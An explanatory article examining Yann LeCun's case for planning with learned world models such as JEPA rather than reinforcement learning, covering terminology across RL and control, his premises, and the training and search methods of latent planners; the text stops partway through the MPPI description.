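# Yann LeCun's case for planning with a world model instead of reinforcement learning

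## Two ways for an agent to choose an action

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers have two broad ways to make it act well. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves the agent's behaviour using the rewards that follow its actions, usually over many attempts. Planning searches for actions with good predicted outcomes each time the agent has to decide, which requires a model of how the world responds. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, recommends planning with a learned model and would use RL only to make corrections. The two approaches share most of their mathematics, and researchers disagree about which methods belong to which.

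### The agent and its score

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup to a mark on a table. The *state* $s_t$ consists of the positions of the cup, the mark and the gripper at time step $t$, and the *action* $a_t$ is a small movement of the gripper. A *transition* rule describes how the state and action lead to the next state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows the two fields' notations for this rule side by side. RL researchers write $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, a draw from a probability distribution. Control engineers, who design the controllers of aircraft and chemical plants, write $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t$, a fixed law plus a disturbance. In both versions the next state depends only on the current state and action, and a problem of this kind is called a Markov decision process. A real robot has to estimate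 the state from camera images and joint readings.

A single number scores each step. RL researchers call it a *reward* and want it high; engineers call it a *cost* and want it low. A cost is a negative reward. For the cup, let the cost be 1 on every step that leaves the cup off the mark and 0 once it is there. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a function that maps what the agent observes directly to an action, and the best policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost:

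$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is short for $c(s_t, a_t)$, the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. At $\gamma = 0.997$, a cost 230 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the same sum started from a particular state $s$, so it gives the total cost still to come if the agent follows the policy from there. Without discounting, the value of a cup position is the expected number of steps left before the cup reaches the mark. Engineers call this quantity the cost-to-go, and they call a policy a feedback law. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a conversion table between the two fields. RL researchers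 use the term *critic* for a neural network that learns to estimate the value function.

Swapping reward for cost only changes the sign. The habits that come with each convention matter more, as *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Planning researchers tend to measure something physical, such as time or energy, and stop counting at the goal. RL researchers often tune the reward until the behaviour looks right, and discount so that an endless sum stays finite. The paper derives conditions under which discounting makes an agent fail to reach its goal. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it stands still. Its total discounted cost for standing still never exceeds 10. If the only route to the goal begins with a push that has an energy cost of 12, the optimal policy is to stand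 still forever.

### Acting from a trained policy

Q-learning is a classic RL method and shows the idea at its barest. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each real step, which costs $c$ and leads to a new state $s'$, it corrects the estimate. In the cost form that Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, use, the correction is

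$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Say the current estimate for "push right" is 5. The robot pushes right, pays 1, and finds itself in a state where the best available action has an estimate of 2. With no discounting, the new evidence puts the total at 3, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway, to 4. After enough of these corrections the robot can act by comparing the stored numbers for its current state and taking the action with the lowest. At no point does it compute where the cup will go.

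A table of numbers is impractical for camera images, so modern methods use neural networks. In actor-critic methods, one network, the critic, estimates values, and a second, the actor, is the policy. Training shifts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. Choosing an action then takes a single pass through the actor, much like a reflex.

A trained policy acts quickly, but it can fail when the physics of the task or its goal changes, because training has encoded both in the same network weights. Vernade and colleagues trained an actor-critic policy on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner with six joints, and it could run after about 200,000 steps of experience. When they later halved the damping in the joints, as lubrication might, the fixed policy performed drastically worse. The runner still needed the same kind of gait, but different torques to produce it. A planner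 with an out-of-date model would go wrong too, though the faulty part would at least be separate from the goal. Similarly, if the mark moves, the cup-pushing robot's policy keeps pushing towards the old one. Designers can avoid this by making the goal an input and training on many goals, which gives a *goal-conditioned* policy.

### Acting from a prediction

The other route starts from a *world model*, a learned predictor of the next state given the current state and an action. The robot can use it to predict the results of different pushes before it touches the cup. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) describes a model as giving reversible access to the world's dynamics. A program can return to the same starting state and test another action as many times as needed, without anyone having to put a real cup back.

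The standard recipe for using such predictions is *model-predictive control* (MPC). From the current state $s$, the controller searches for the sequence of actions that solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \;\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(\hat s_k, a_k) + V(\hat s_H), \qquad \hat s_0 = s,\quad \hat s_{k+1} = f(\hat s_k, a_k)$$

Hats mark predicted states, $f$ is now the model, and $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of future steps that the plan covers. The robot might compare two plans. The model predicts that two pushes to the right will leave the cup one centimetre short, and that a push to the right and a push away will leave it six centimetres off. The robot chooses the first plan but executes only the first push. Then it looks again, finds that the cup has skidded sideways, and makes a new plan from there. Looking again after each push makes an imperfect model usable because errors have less time to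 build up.

The last term, $V(\hat s_H)$, stands for all the cost beyond the horizon. It is a value function, the same object that RL learns. Reiter and colleagues note that engineers often set it to zero, and that a good estimate permits a shorter horizon and so less computation in the search. They also say that MPC "defines a policy", since it returns an action for every state. That is correct in their vocabulary, but the narrower sense of "policy", a direct mapping from state to action with no search, is more useful for LeCun's argument because it keeps policies distinct from planning.

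LeCun's preferred world model is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and the model learns to predict the next latent state rather than the next image. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, a paper with LeCun among its authors, plan with such a model. For the cup, their method would amount to this: photograph the cup on the mark, encode the photograph as a latent state $z_g$, and search for the actions that minimise

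$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \lVert z_g - \hat z_k \rVert$$

the summed distance between the goal and the predicted latent states $\hat z_k$. A new task needs a new cost and no retraining of the model. Sobal and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated navigation task by reversing the sign of the cost, so that an agent that had been seeking a given state now avoided it. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same scheme to a real robot arm that grasps and moves objects towards a goal image, at about 16 seconds of computation per action.

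### Three distinctions that the labels run together

The contrast so far, trained reflex against foresight, mixes three questions. A system can answer them in different combinations.

Q-learning does not learn a model, so it is called *model-free*, while a method with an explicit model is *model-based*. The distinction is not entirely sharp. Many model-free methods store past transitions in a memory called a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, and Vernade and colleagues observe that this memory can be seen as a crude model of the dynamics.

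An agent can have a world model without using it to search when it acts. The third version of Dreamer, an RL system described by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learns a world model and trains its actor and critic on imagined sequences 16 steps long. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without lookahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning such as MPC. According to the overview, a decision-time planner can learn its model without rewards and then pursue any reward function, but it is much slower to act.

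Two agents can both learn a model and search with it, yet differ in whether the model learns from reward or from predicting what happens next. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which runs a tree search before every move, using 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Its model is trained to predict only the reward, the value, and the move probabilities that the search arrives at. It never has to predict what the board or screen will look like, so it can drop any detail that has no bearing on those three targets. A JEPA instead learns by predicting what happens next, without a reward.

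| System | Learns a model? | Searches when it acts? | What training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Rewards |
| Dreamer | Yes | No | Observations and rewards for the model; predicted rewards for the policy |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | Rewards, plus the results of its own searches |
| MPC with a JEPA | Yes | Yes | Observations and actions; the cost enters only at decision time |

MuZero is listed under search, but Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the fully trained system played Atari games well even with a single simulation, that is, from its policy network alone. They suggest that the network had by then absorbed the benefits of the search.

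The distinction in the last row is about when scores are used. "Reward-free" describes only the training. Sobal and colleagues' training data contain no scores, and the trained model doesn't depend on which goal somebody later chooses. The planner does then minimise a cost that scores states, and a cost is only a negative reward. In Q-learning, Dreamer and MuZero, by contrast, the score shapes what the networks learn.

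### Where the border runs

Dreamer and MuZero fall between Q-learning and a JEPA planner because each learns a model and also learns from reward. Nearly everyone calls them *model-based RL*, but people disagree about whether a JEPA planner is also a kind of model-based RL.

*Reinforcement Learning* treats MPC as one of the two main branches of model-based RL. Moerland and colleagues classify it as planning instead, because they define RL by what a system stores. Under their definition, a system that stores a policy or value function for the whole state space is doing RL, while one that computes a plan for the current state and then discards it is planning, even if its model was learned. They chose this test partly because of AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which many researchers regard as RL even though it searches with the known rules of the game. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning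 for neuroscience* (2023), "model-based" means simulating the consequences of actions at decision time, which, taken strictly, would exclude Dreamer. The glossary in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), written for readers who know the vocabulary of only one of the two fields, equates "planning" with having a known mathematical model and "learning" with having none, which leaves no obvious place for planning with a learned model.

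History explains some of this. According to Vernade and colleagues, RL developed in simulators, where an agent can fail millions of times with little harm and researchers compete on benchmark scores. Control engineers worked with physical machines, so they usually began with equations for the machine, put stability and safety before optimality, and expected proofs. They have also long fitted models to data, which they call system identification. So a control engineer would see a robot that plans with a learned model as doing control with a new kind of fitted model, while many RL researchers would see it as doing a branch of RL.

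Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that the line between RL and optimal control blurs when the dynamics are unknown, but they still distinguish the two. They use "RL" for methods that train a policy function on reward information, explicitly or implicitly, and "optimal control" for methods that use a dynamics model to search explicitly, when acting, for the actions that best serve an objective. Including implicit reward information lets them count goal-conditioned methods as RL even when the recorded data have no reward labels, because those methods can make their own labels by treating recorded states as goals. Their own planner falls under optimal control.

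Q-learning, Dreamer and the JEPA planner each fit only one of these definitions, but a system can fit both. MuZero does, because it trains a policy on rewards and also searches with a dynamics model. By Moerland and colleagues' test, a JEPA planner would also count as RL if its designers gave it a learned value function to estimate costs beyond its planning horizon.

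## What LeCun claims, premise by premise

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper posted on OpenReview, LeCun (2022) called his proposed agent "more similar to optimal control than to reinforcement learning". In later lectures he has told researchers to abandon RL, but in an interview he said that they should not abandon it completely. The milder advice is much easier to defend.

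### Abandon or minimise

The 2022 remark comes from a section headed "Reward is not enough", a reply to "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues. LeCun gave two reasons for the comparison with control. First, his agent would learn most of what it knows without acting. Second, it would compute its own costs from the states it observes or predicts, whereas an RL agent usually receives its reward from the environment without knowing how that reward is calculated. He granted that model-based RL could need far less experience than model-free RL, but argued that reward plays "a relatively minor role" if the model learns by predicting the state of the world.

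LeCun is blunter in his lectures. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a seminar at New York University, LeCun (2025) told researchers to "Abandon Reinforcement Learning" in favour of MPC, and to use RL "only when planning doesn't yield the predicted outcome", to correct the critic or the world model. LeCun (2026) repeated the advice word for word in *World Models*, an April lecture at Brown University. The advice goes back at least to March 2024, when Lex Fridman read it out to him in an interview. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun first agrees with it, then moments later says that RL "should not be abandoned completely". He says researchers should minimise its use because it needs so many samples.

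LeCun makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a machine should first learn about the world mainly by observation, then use as little RL as possible. Many people who train policies could accept that. Dreamer goes some way towards it, since its policy learns from imagined experience and so needs fewer real trials. Language models go further, because they learn to predict text before any RL begins, although LeCun rejects them on other grounds.

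The strong claim is that when an agent acts, it should search with a model instead of relying on a policy trained on reward. LeCun applied this to chatbots in the Fridman interview. Developers often train a network to predict how people will rate an answer, then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. He thought it would be much more efficient to keep the network as an objective and plan answers that score well on it. The strong claim still allows a fast policy, which the agent in the 2022 paper can train without reward by copying the plans its search has found.

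### What counts as a repair

In the interview, LeCun says that a plan can go wrong because the objective doesn't reflect what the agent should pursue or because the world model mispredicts. He says that correcting either one is "in the realm of RL". He also includes play in that realm, where an agent explores situations that its model predicts badly, before a mistake there becomes dangerous.

This is a loose use of the term "RL". If RL means improving a policy or value function from rewards, then correcting a world model isn't RL. The robot predicts where the cup will go, sees where it went, and adjusts its model to reduce the error, without using a reward. LeCun uses the term more narrowly in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he describes RL as the problem of crediting a final result to the individual moves that led to it. He also treats curiosity there as a way of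 correcting a model, but doesn't call it RL.

Repairing the critic, however, is RL in the ordinary sense. In the 2022 design the cost of a state is

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

The designer fixes the intrinsic cost $IC$, which measures immediate discomfort such as a collision or a low battery. The trainable critic $TC$ estimates the discomfort still to come. In the simplest version it takes a past state $s_\tau$ from memory, together with the intrinsic cost recorded $\delta$ steps later, and adjusts itself to reduce

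$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the robot nudges the cup to the table's edge, and three steps later the cup falls. The critic learns to assign a high cost to a cup at the edge. LeCun notes the similarity to A2C, a standard actor-critic method. The agent stores states and costs after every action, so this training need not wait for a plan to fail. The 2022 agent therefore does more RL in normal operation than the later slogan allows.

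### The position of AMI Labs

LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which had raised over $1 billion to develop his approach, according to Brown University (2026). A slide in his Brown lecture divides agents into those that act by trained reflex and those that plan. He puts agents based on language models in the first group, saying this is how they work "(or don't work)", and AMI Labs' own agents in the second. The company promises systems that can do new tasks without prior training and that are "controllable and safe". This division is too simple, because MuZero belongs to both groups, and LeCun concedes in the conversation with Manyika that language models which generate many answers and pick the best are doing a primitive kind of search.

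He may have given the point about RL less prominence since. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese account of his keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV in September 2026, lists three closing recommendations: stop pursuing generative models, stop working on language models, and turn to joint embeddings and world models. None of them mentions RL. This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because the account is edited and he still measures intelligence in the talk partly by how few attempts a new task takes. Research on repairs has also continued. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), a November newsletter, describes work by Wang, LeCun and two colleagues on a world model that responds to mismatches with reality while planning.

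### The argument

LeCun's reasons are spread over the paper, the lectures and the interviews. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Model-free RL needs very many trials to learn a skill.
2. It needs them because a reward carries little information, and because an agent cannot differentiate the real world.
3. A machine can learn most of what it needs to know about the world by prediction, without reward.
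4. Given a world model and a cost, an agent can find actions for a new task by search.
5. Researchers can make the model and the search good enough for real tasks.
6. Explicit costs make such an agent controllable.

Therefore RL should shrink to a repair role.

Premises 1 to 3 support only the weak claim. Someone could accept all three and still train a policy inside the learned model, as Dreamer does. The argument for replacing that policy with a search also requires premises 4 and 5. Controllability is a separate reason for planning, and would remain one even if RL became efficient.

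**Many trials.** LeCun calls model-free RL "extremely sample-inefficient, at least when compared with human and animal learning", and his usual example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. A model-free agent would refute this premise by learning a physical skill from scratch in about as many real attempts as a person needs. Success after a million simulated attempts would not refute it, but would make it matter less. LeCun worries that real interactions are "expensive and dangerous", which is true of cars but much less true of board games, or of programs that a machine can run and check by itself.

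**The cause.** Suppose the robot takes action $a_0$, reaches state $s_1 = f(s_0, a_0)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_1)$. To improve the action, it would help to know how the cost changes as the action changes:

$$\frac{dc}{da_0} = \frac{\partial c}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_0}$$

If the model and the cost are both neural networks, a computer can calculate how the cost changes with the outcome and how the outcome changes with the action. In the real world, the robot doesn't know how the outcome changes with the action, and in most RL problems it doesn't know how the cost changes with the outcome either. It has to try slightly different actions and compare the costs, which LeCun calls "slow and potentially dangerous". For an arm with seven joints, the simplest comparison takes eight attempts, one as a baseline and one for each joint, and the robot has to repeat them because of noise.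 Actor-critic methods reduce the problem. LeCun acknowledges that a critic supplies a differentiable approximation of future reward, though the critic has to learn from rewards first.

Researchers could test this explanation by giving RL agents richer feedback or a differentiable simulator. If the agents still needed about as many trials, the explanation would be wrong even though the first premise was right. One rival explanation is poor exploration, since a robot that never gets the cup near the mark has nothing useful to learn from, however informative the feedback would be there.

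**Learning by prediction.** LeCun relies heavily on evidence from infants. The 2022 paper includes a chart by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux of the ages at which babies grasp object permanence, gravity and other basic concepts, and LeCun argues that they learn much of this by watching. In the Brown lecture, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes through the optic nerves, slightly more than the text used to train a typical language model. This byte count is a weak measure of knowledge, since one moment's view is nearly the same as the next.

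A more serious difficulty is that watching doesn't show an agent what its own actions would do. LeCun says that the quality of a world model will depend on the diversity of its training data, whether sequences of states or triplets of state, action and resulting state. Someone has to act to produce those triplets. In the interview he expects to need "mostly observation, maybe a little bit of interactions". The premise would fail if a world model needed as many interactions as RL needs trials. It would also fail if predictive training regularly discarded details that tasks depend on, which is a real possibility for a JEPA, since it is designed to ignore whatever it cannot predict.

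**Finding actions by search.** This can fail if nobody can write down the cost function or if the search takes too long. A photograph of the cup on the mark works as a goal, but no single photograph defines a tidy kitchen. LeCun's 2025 slides list learning cost functions among the unsolved problems.

LeCun himself gives the best example of the other failure. In the conversation with Manyika, he recalls the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They hoped to solve any problem by search as long as they could check a proposed answer, but had not realised that such searches are usually intractable. In the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, there are 181,440 different tours of 10 cities and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ of 20. LeCun proposes searching in a continuous space of abstract representations,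 where gradients can guide the search. The world model then has to make problems smooth as well as predict correctly.

The premise that world models will become good enough for planning is a forecast, so no single experiment could refute it. It would count heavily against the premise if prediction errors over long horizons stayed large despite more data and computing power, especially if planners kept choosing the actions the model was wrong about. LeCun treats the question as open, and his list of problems to solve includes planning with inaccurate world models, under uncertainty and at several levels of detail.

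**Control.** In the same slides, LeCun calls for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The agent would choose only actions that minimise its stated costs, including guardrail costs on unsafe states. A planner that did harm while predicting that every cost would stay low would be a counterexample. The claim is also comparative, so testing it requires a comparison with agents trained on reward for the same tasks.

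### An old idea in control

LeCun doesn't claim to have originated any of the individual ideas in the 2022 paper, which he presents as a proposal for combining them. He traces the use of world models to optimal control in the 1950s, and says that by 1978 engineers were learning such models while a plant was running. By the early 1990s, researchers were training neural networks to serve as world models. He also identifies precursors within RL, including Richard Sutton's 1991 Dyna architecture.

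In the Brown lecture, LeCun singles out the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure of 1962. An engineer using a procedure of this kind guesses the whole sequence of actions and runs the equations of motion forward to find its cost. The engineer then works backward through the same equations to find how a small change in each action would affect the cost, adjusts all the actions, and repeats. The backward pass is essentially the calculation used to train neural networks, a connection LeCun worked out in a 1988 paper.

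LeCun says his approach differs from classical control because the agent learns its world model and cost function. Decades of successful MPC are good evidence that search works when the model is accurate and the cost is well defined. But most of those controllers used equations that engineers had derived for a particular machine, so their success is little evidence about how well search works with a model learned from video.

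### What the 2022 design leaves open

LeCun expected that making the system work would take many years, and acknowledged that some flaws might be impossible to fix within the design. He did not know whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA, with several levels of abstraction, and train it from video. He also did not specify the search method. Gradients may not help much when actions are discrete or when a small change in action makes the cost function jump, and the agent would then need another kind of search.

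The largest gap in LeCun's proposal concerns subgoals. His standard example of planning with them is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. Nobody plans such a trip as a sequence of muscle movements. The traveller starts with the goal of reducing the distance to Paris, which leads to the subgoal of reaching the airport, which leads to that of finding a taxi. In the 2022 design, a module called the configurator breaks up the task and sets the cost function for each part. LeCun calls this module the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, and he doesn't specify how it would find the subgoals or learn to find them.

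Two papers from late 2026 fill in part of this. *H-JEPA* (2026) presents a hierarchy of world models trained without reward, in which each level predicts further ahead and in less detail than the one below. Its planner did better than a single-level planner with a fraction of the computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) explains how such levels work together. In a four-level version, one prediction covers 5 steps at the bottom level, then 10, 20 and 40 at the levels above. Each level searches for a plan, and the first predicted state in that plan becomes the goal for the level below, which has two of its own predictions to reach it. The bottom level carries out 10 real steps before the whole system plans again.

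These subgoals are points spaced at fixed intervals along a predicted path. LeCun's configurator would also have to identify the different jobs in a task and give each its own test of success, such as whether a nut is on its screw. In a hierarchy of this kind, one level can set a target for the next without any reward, but the user still has to supply the goal at the top.

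## How an agent plans with a learned world model

Researchers first train a JEPA's encoder and predictor on recordings, then use them to search for a plan once someone supplies a goal. Sobal and colleagues call their version Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM). Its formulas are a good guide to this family of systems, since later ones mostly change one part at a time.

### Training the model

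The data for PLDM's simplest test are recordings of a dot moving around two rooms. Each recording alternates images and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and contains no rewards. The encoder $h_\theta$ compresses the first image into a latent state. The predictor $f_\theta$ then works forward from it using only the actions:

$$\hat z_0 = h_\theta(s_0), \qquad \hat z_t = f_\theta(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

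The encoder also compresses each later image, which gives the latent states $z_t = h_\theta(s_t)$ that the predictor should have produced. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z_{t,b} - z_{t,b} \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recordings in a training batch, $b$ indexes them, and $H$ is the number of steps the model predicts ahead. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so the loss also penalises small errors that grow over several steps, as they would in a plan. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) instead train a newer JEPA to predict one step at a time, starting each prediction from a real latent state.

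Huang (2026) points out in *VJEPA* that JEPA world models mostly predict a single outcome, with no estimate of uncertainty. If a cup is equally likely to skid left or right, training on squared errors pulls the prediction towards the average of the two latent states, which may not describe either outcome.

### Collapse and how to prevent it

The prediction loss has a perfect and useless solution. Let the encoder map every image to the same list of numbers $c$, and let the predictor return $c$ whatever the action:

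$$h_\theta(s) = c, \qquad f_\theta(c, a) = c$$

Every prediction is then exactly right and the loss is zero, but the latent state contains no information about the dot, so all plans have the same cost. Researchers call this *collapse*. Training a JEPA can change the target as well as the prediction, whereas a model that predicts pixels has a fixed target, the real next image.

PLDM adds terms to the loss that make collapse expensive. The most direct one requires each of the $D$ numbers in the latent state to vary across the batch:

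$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{HD} \sum_{t} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \max\!\left(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_{t,:,j}) + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The penalty applies when the standard deviation of entry $j$ falls below a threshold $\gamma$; the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ only keeps the square root well behaved. An encoder could still meet this requirement by copying one varying number into all $D$ places. A covariance term prevents that by penalising entries that rise and fall together:

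$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i \neq j} \left[C(Z_t)\right]_{ij}^2$$

where $C(Z_t)$ is the covariance matrix of the batch at step $t$.

Maes and colleagues use a single term, SIGReg, in place of all PLDM's extra terms. It pushes the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has equal spread in every direction. Testing for that in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the latent states $Z$ onto $M$ random directions $u^{(m)}$ and tests each one-dimensional result:

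$$\text{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} T\!\left(Z u^{(m)}\right)$$

The statistic $T$ measures how far a list of numbers departs from a standard bell curve. If the latent states collapse, their projections onto any direction are nearly identical, so $T$ is large. Maes and colleagues use 1,024 directions and report that the number hardly matters, so only the weight on this term needs tuning.

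Neither approach is enough when the scenery changes between recordings. If every recording of a robot comes from a different kitchen, an encoder could describe the wallpaper and ignore the robot. The latent states would then vary between recordings as much as the penalties require, and they would be trivial to predict because the wallpaper never changes within a recording. *H-JEPA* proves that, when scenes vary enough, no penalty on the overall distribution of latent states can rule out this solution.

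PLDM therefore includes terms that compare latent states over time. One of them, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{time-var}}$, applies the variance penalty within each recording, so that the latent state has to change as the recording goes on. But a turning fan changes too. Another term trains a small network $g$ to work out which action the agent took between two consecutive latent states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}} = \sum_{t} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b=1}^{N} \lVert a_{t,b} - g(z_{t,b}, z_{t+1,b}) \rVert^2$$

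Neither wallpaper nor a fan gives any clue to the action. With a last term that discourages abrupt jumps between consecutive latent states, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-var}} + \delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-sim}} + \omega \mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}}$$

and the designer has to tune all five weights.

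The action term matters in practice. *H-JEPA* describes models trained on DROID, a large set of real robot recordings in which the scene, lighting and objects keep changing. With SIGReg alone, the latent states stayed varied, but the resulting plans worked about as well as leaving the arm still. Adding the action term fixed this. Its use is in tension with LeCun's hope that machines will learn mostly by watching, because it needs recordings that include the actions.

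Researchers can avoid this problem by taking an encoder already trained on images or video, freezing it, and training only the predictor. The target is then fixed, so it cannot collapse. V-JEPA 2 does this with an encoder trained on video without actions, though that earlier training needs its own safeguards. The drawback is that the planner gets only the details the encoder preserves. Pretrained encoders can also produce large descriptions of each image. DINO-WM, a planner with a frozen encoder, uses about 200 times as many tokens, or blocks of numbers, per image as Maes and colleagues' model, which plans up to 48 times faster.

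### From a goal image to a plan

PLDM's cost, as in the cup example, is the sum of the distances from each predicted latent state to the latent state of the goal image. Suppose an agent stands at position 0 on a line and its goal is position 3. Each action $a$ lies between −1 and 1, and the model predicts that the next position is $x' = x + a$. The plan (1, 1, 1) passes through positions 1, 2 and 3, so its cost is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Every other three-step plan has a higher cost.

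LeWorldModel measures only the distance at the end of the plan. An agent can reach 3 in five steps by moving at full speed and then waiting, or by moving 0.6 each step. The final distance is the same for both plans, but the distances after each step add up to 3 for the fast plan and 6 for the slow one. Minimising the sum therefore favours getting there early. It also penalises detours, which is a problem if a gripper has to move away from the goal to fetch a cup.

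Either cost requires distance in the latent space to be a useful measure of progress, but PLDM's loss doesn't guarantee that. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall may have similar latent states even though the route between them is long.

### Three ways to search

Even a short plan involves many numbers, and the planner has to choose them all together. For a robot arm with seven numbers per action, a six-step plan has 42. JEPA planners mostly use one of three methods to choose the numbers.

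**Gradient descent** is essentially the Kelley-Bryson procedure with a learned model in place of the engineer's equations. The planner starts with a guess and repeatedly moves all the actions a little in the direction that lowers the predicted cost $C$:

$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \mathbf{a} - \eta \,\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} C(\mathbf{a})$$

If the cost is the squared distance to the goal at the end of a three-step plan, and the actions start at (0, 0, 0), the derivative of the cost with respect to each action is −6. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the first update raises each action to 0.6 and moves the predicted endpoint to 1.8. The second raises each action to 0.84, and with further updates the actions approach (1, 1, 1).

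Gradient search takes little computing time. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) timed several methods on the same LeWorldModel and compared them with a network trained to output actions directly. Gradient search took about twice as long per plan as that network, MPPI about 30 times as long, and the cross-entropy method more than 100 times as long.

Gradient-based planning fails when the slope of the cost is uninformative. In a simulated maze, *H-JEPA* found that distances in the lowest-level latent space were almost constant except close to the goal, so small changes to a distant agent's plan barely changed the cost. Following the slope can also lead to a dead end, for example when a wall stands between the agent and the goal and every small step around it increases the distance. The result then depends on the starting plan. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran H-JEPA's gradient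 planner three times on the same 50 maze tasks with the same world model, changing only the random starting plans. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, but 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run. Using five times as many starting plans at the lowest level did not improve the average success rate. Gradients can also lead the planner to actions that look good only because of errors in the model.

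**The cross-entropy method** (CEM) needs no gradients. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out the procedure for a latent world model:

1. Draw $N$ action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. Run the predictor on each sequence and compute its cost.
3. Keep the $K$ sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
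4. Set $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to the mean and covariance of the elites.
5. Repeat from the first step, and after a fixed number of rounds return $\mu$ as the plan.

Suppose the first round draws only four plans: (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), (−0.3, 0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) and (−0.6, −0.2, 0.3). The model predicts that they end at 1.5, 0.6, 2.1 and −0.5. If the planner keeps the two that end closest to 3, the new mean is (0.7, 0.45, 0.65), with a predicted endpoint of 1.8. The next round draws plans around this mean. Real planners use many more plans, commonly 300 in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 for every decision.

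CEM does badly when good plans are so rare that random draws miss them, which becomes more likely as plans get longer. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), CEM's success rate on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, fell from 61.4% at the shortest of five horizons to 2.8% at the longest. CEM can also narrow its search too early. If the first elites happen to be alike, the covariance shrinks and later rounds search only near them.

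A variant of CEM called iCEM carries some elites over to the next round and draws smoother action sequences. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), switching from CEM to iCEM raised the number of successes on 96 tasks from 62 to 71 with one world model and from 68 to 78 with another. According to the paper's diagnostic test, 19 of the 25 remaining failures with the first model and 14 of the 18 with the second were still failures of search, in which the planner did not find a good plan that the world model could have recognized.

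**Model-predictive path integral control** (MPPI), the method in PLDM, also draws random sequences. But each sequence influences the new plan in proportion to a weight that falls exponentially with its cost:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-C_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-C_i/\tau}}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{a}^{(j)}$$

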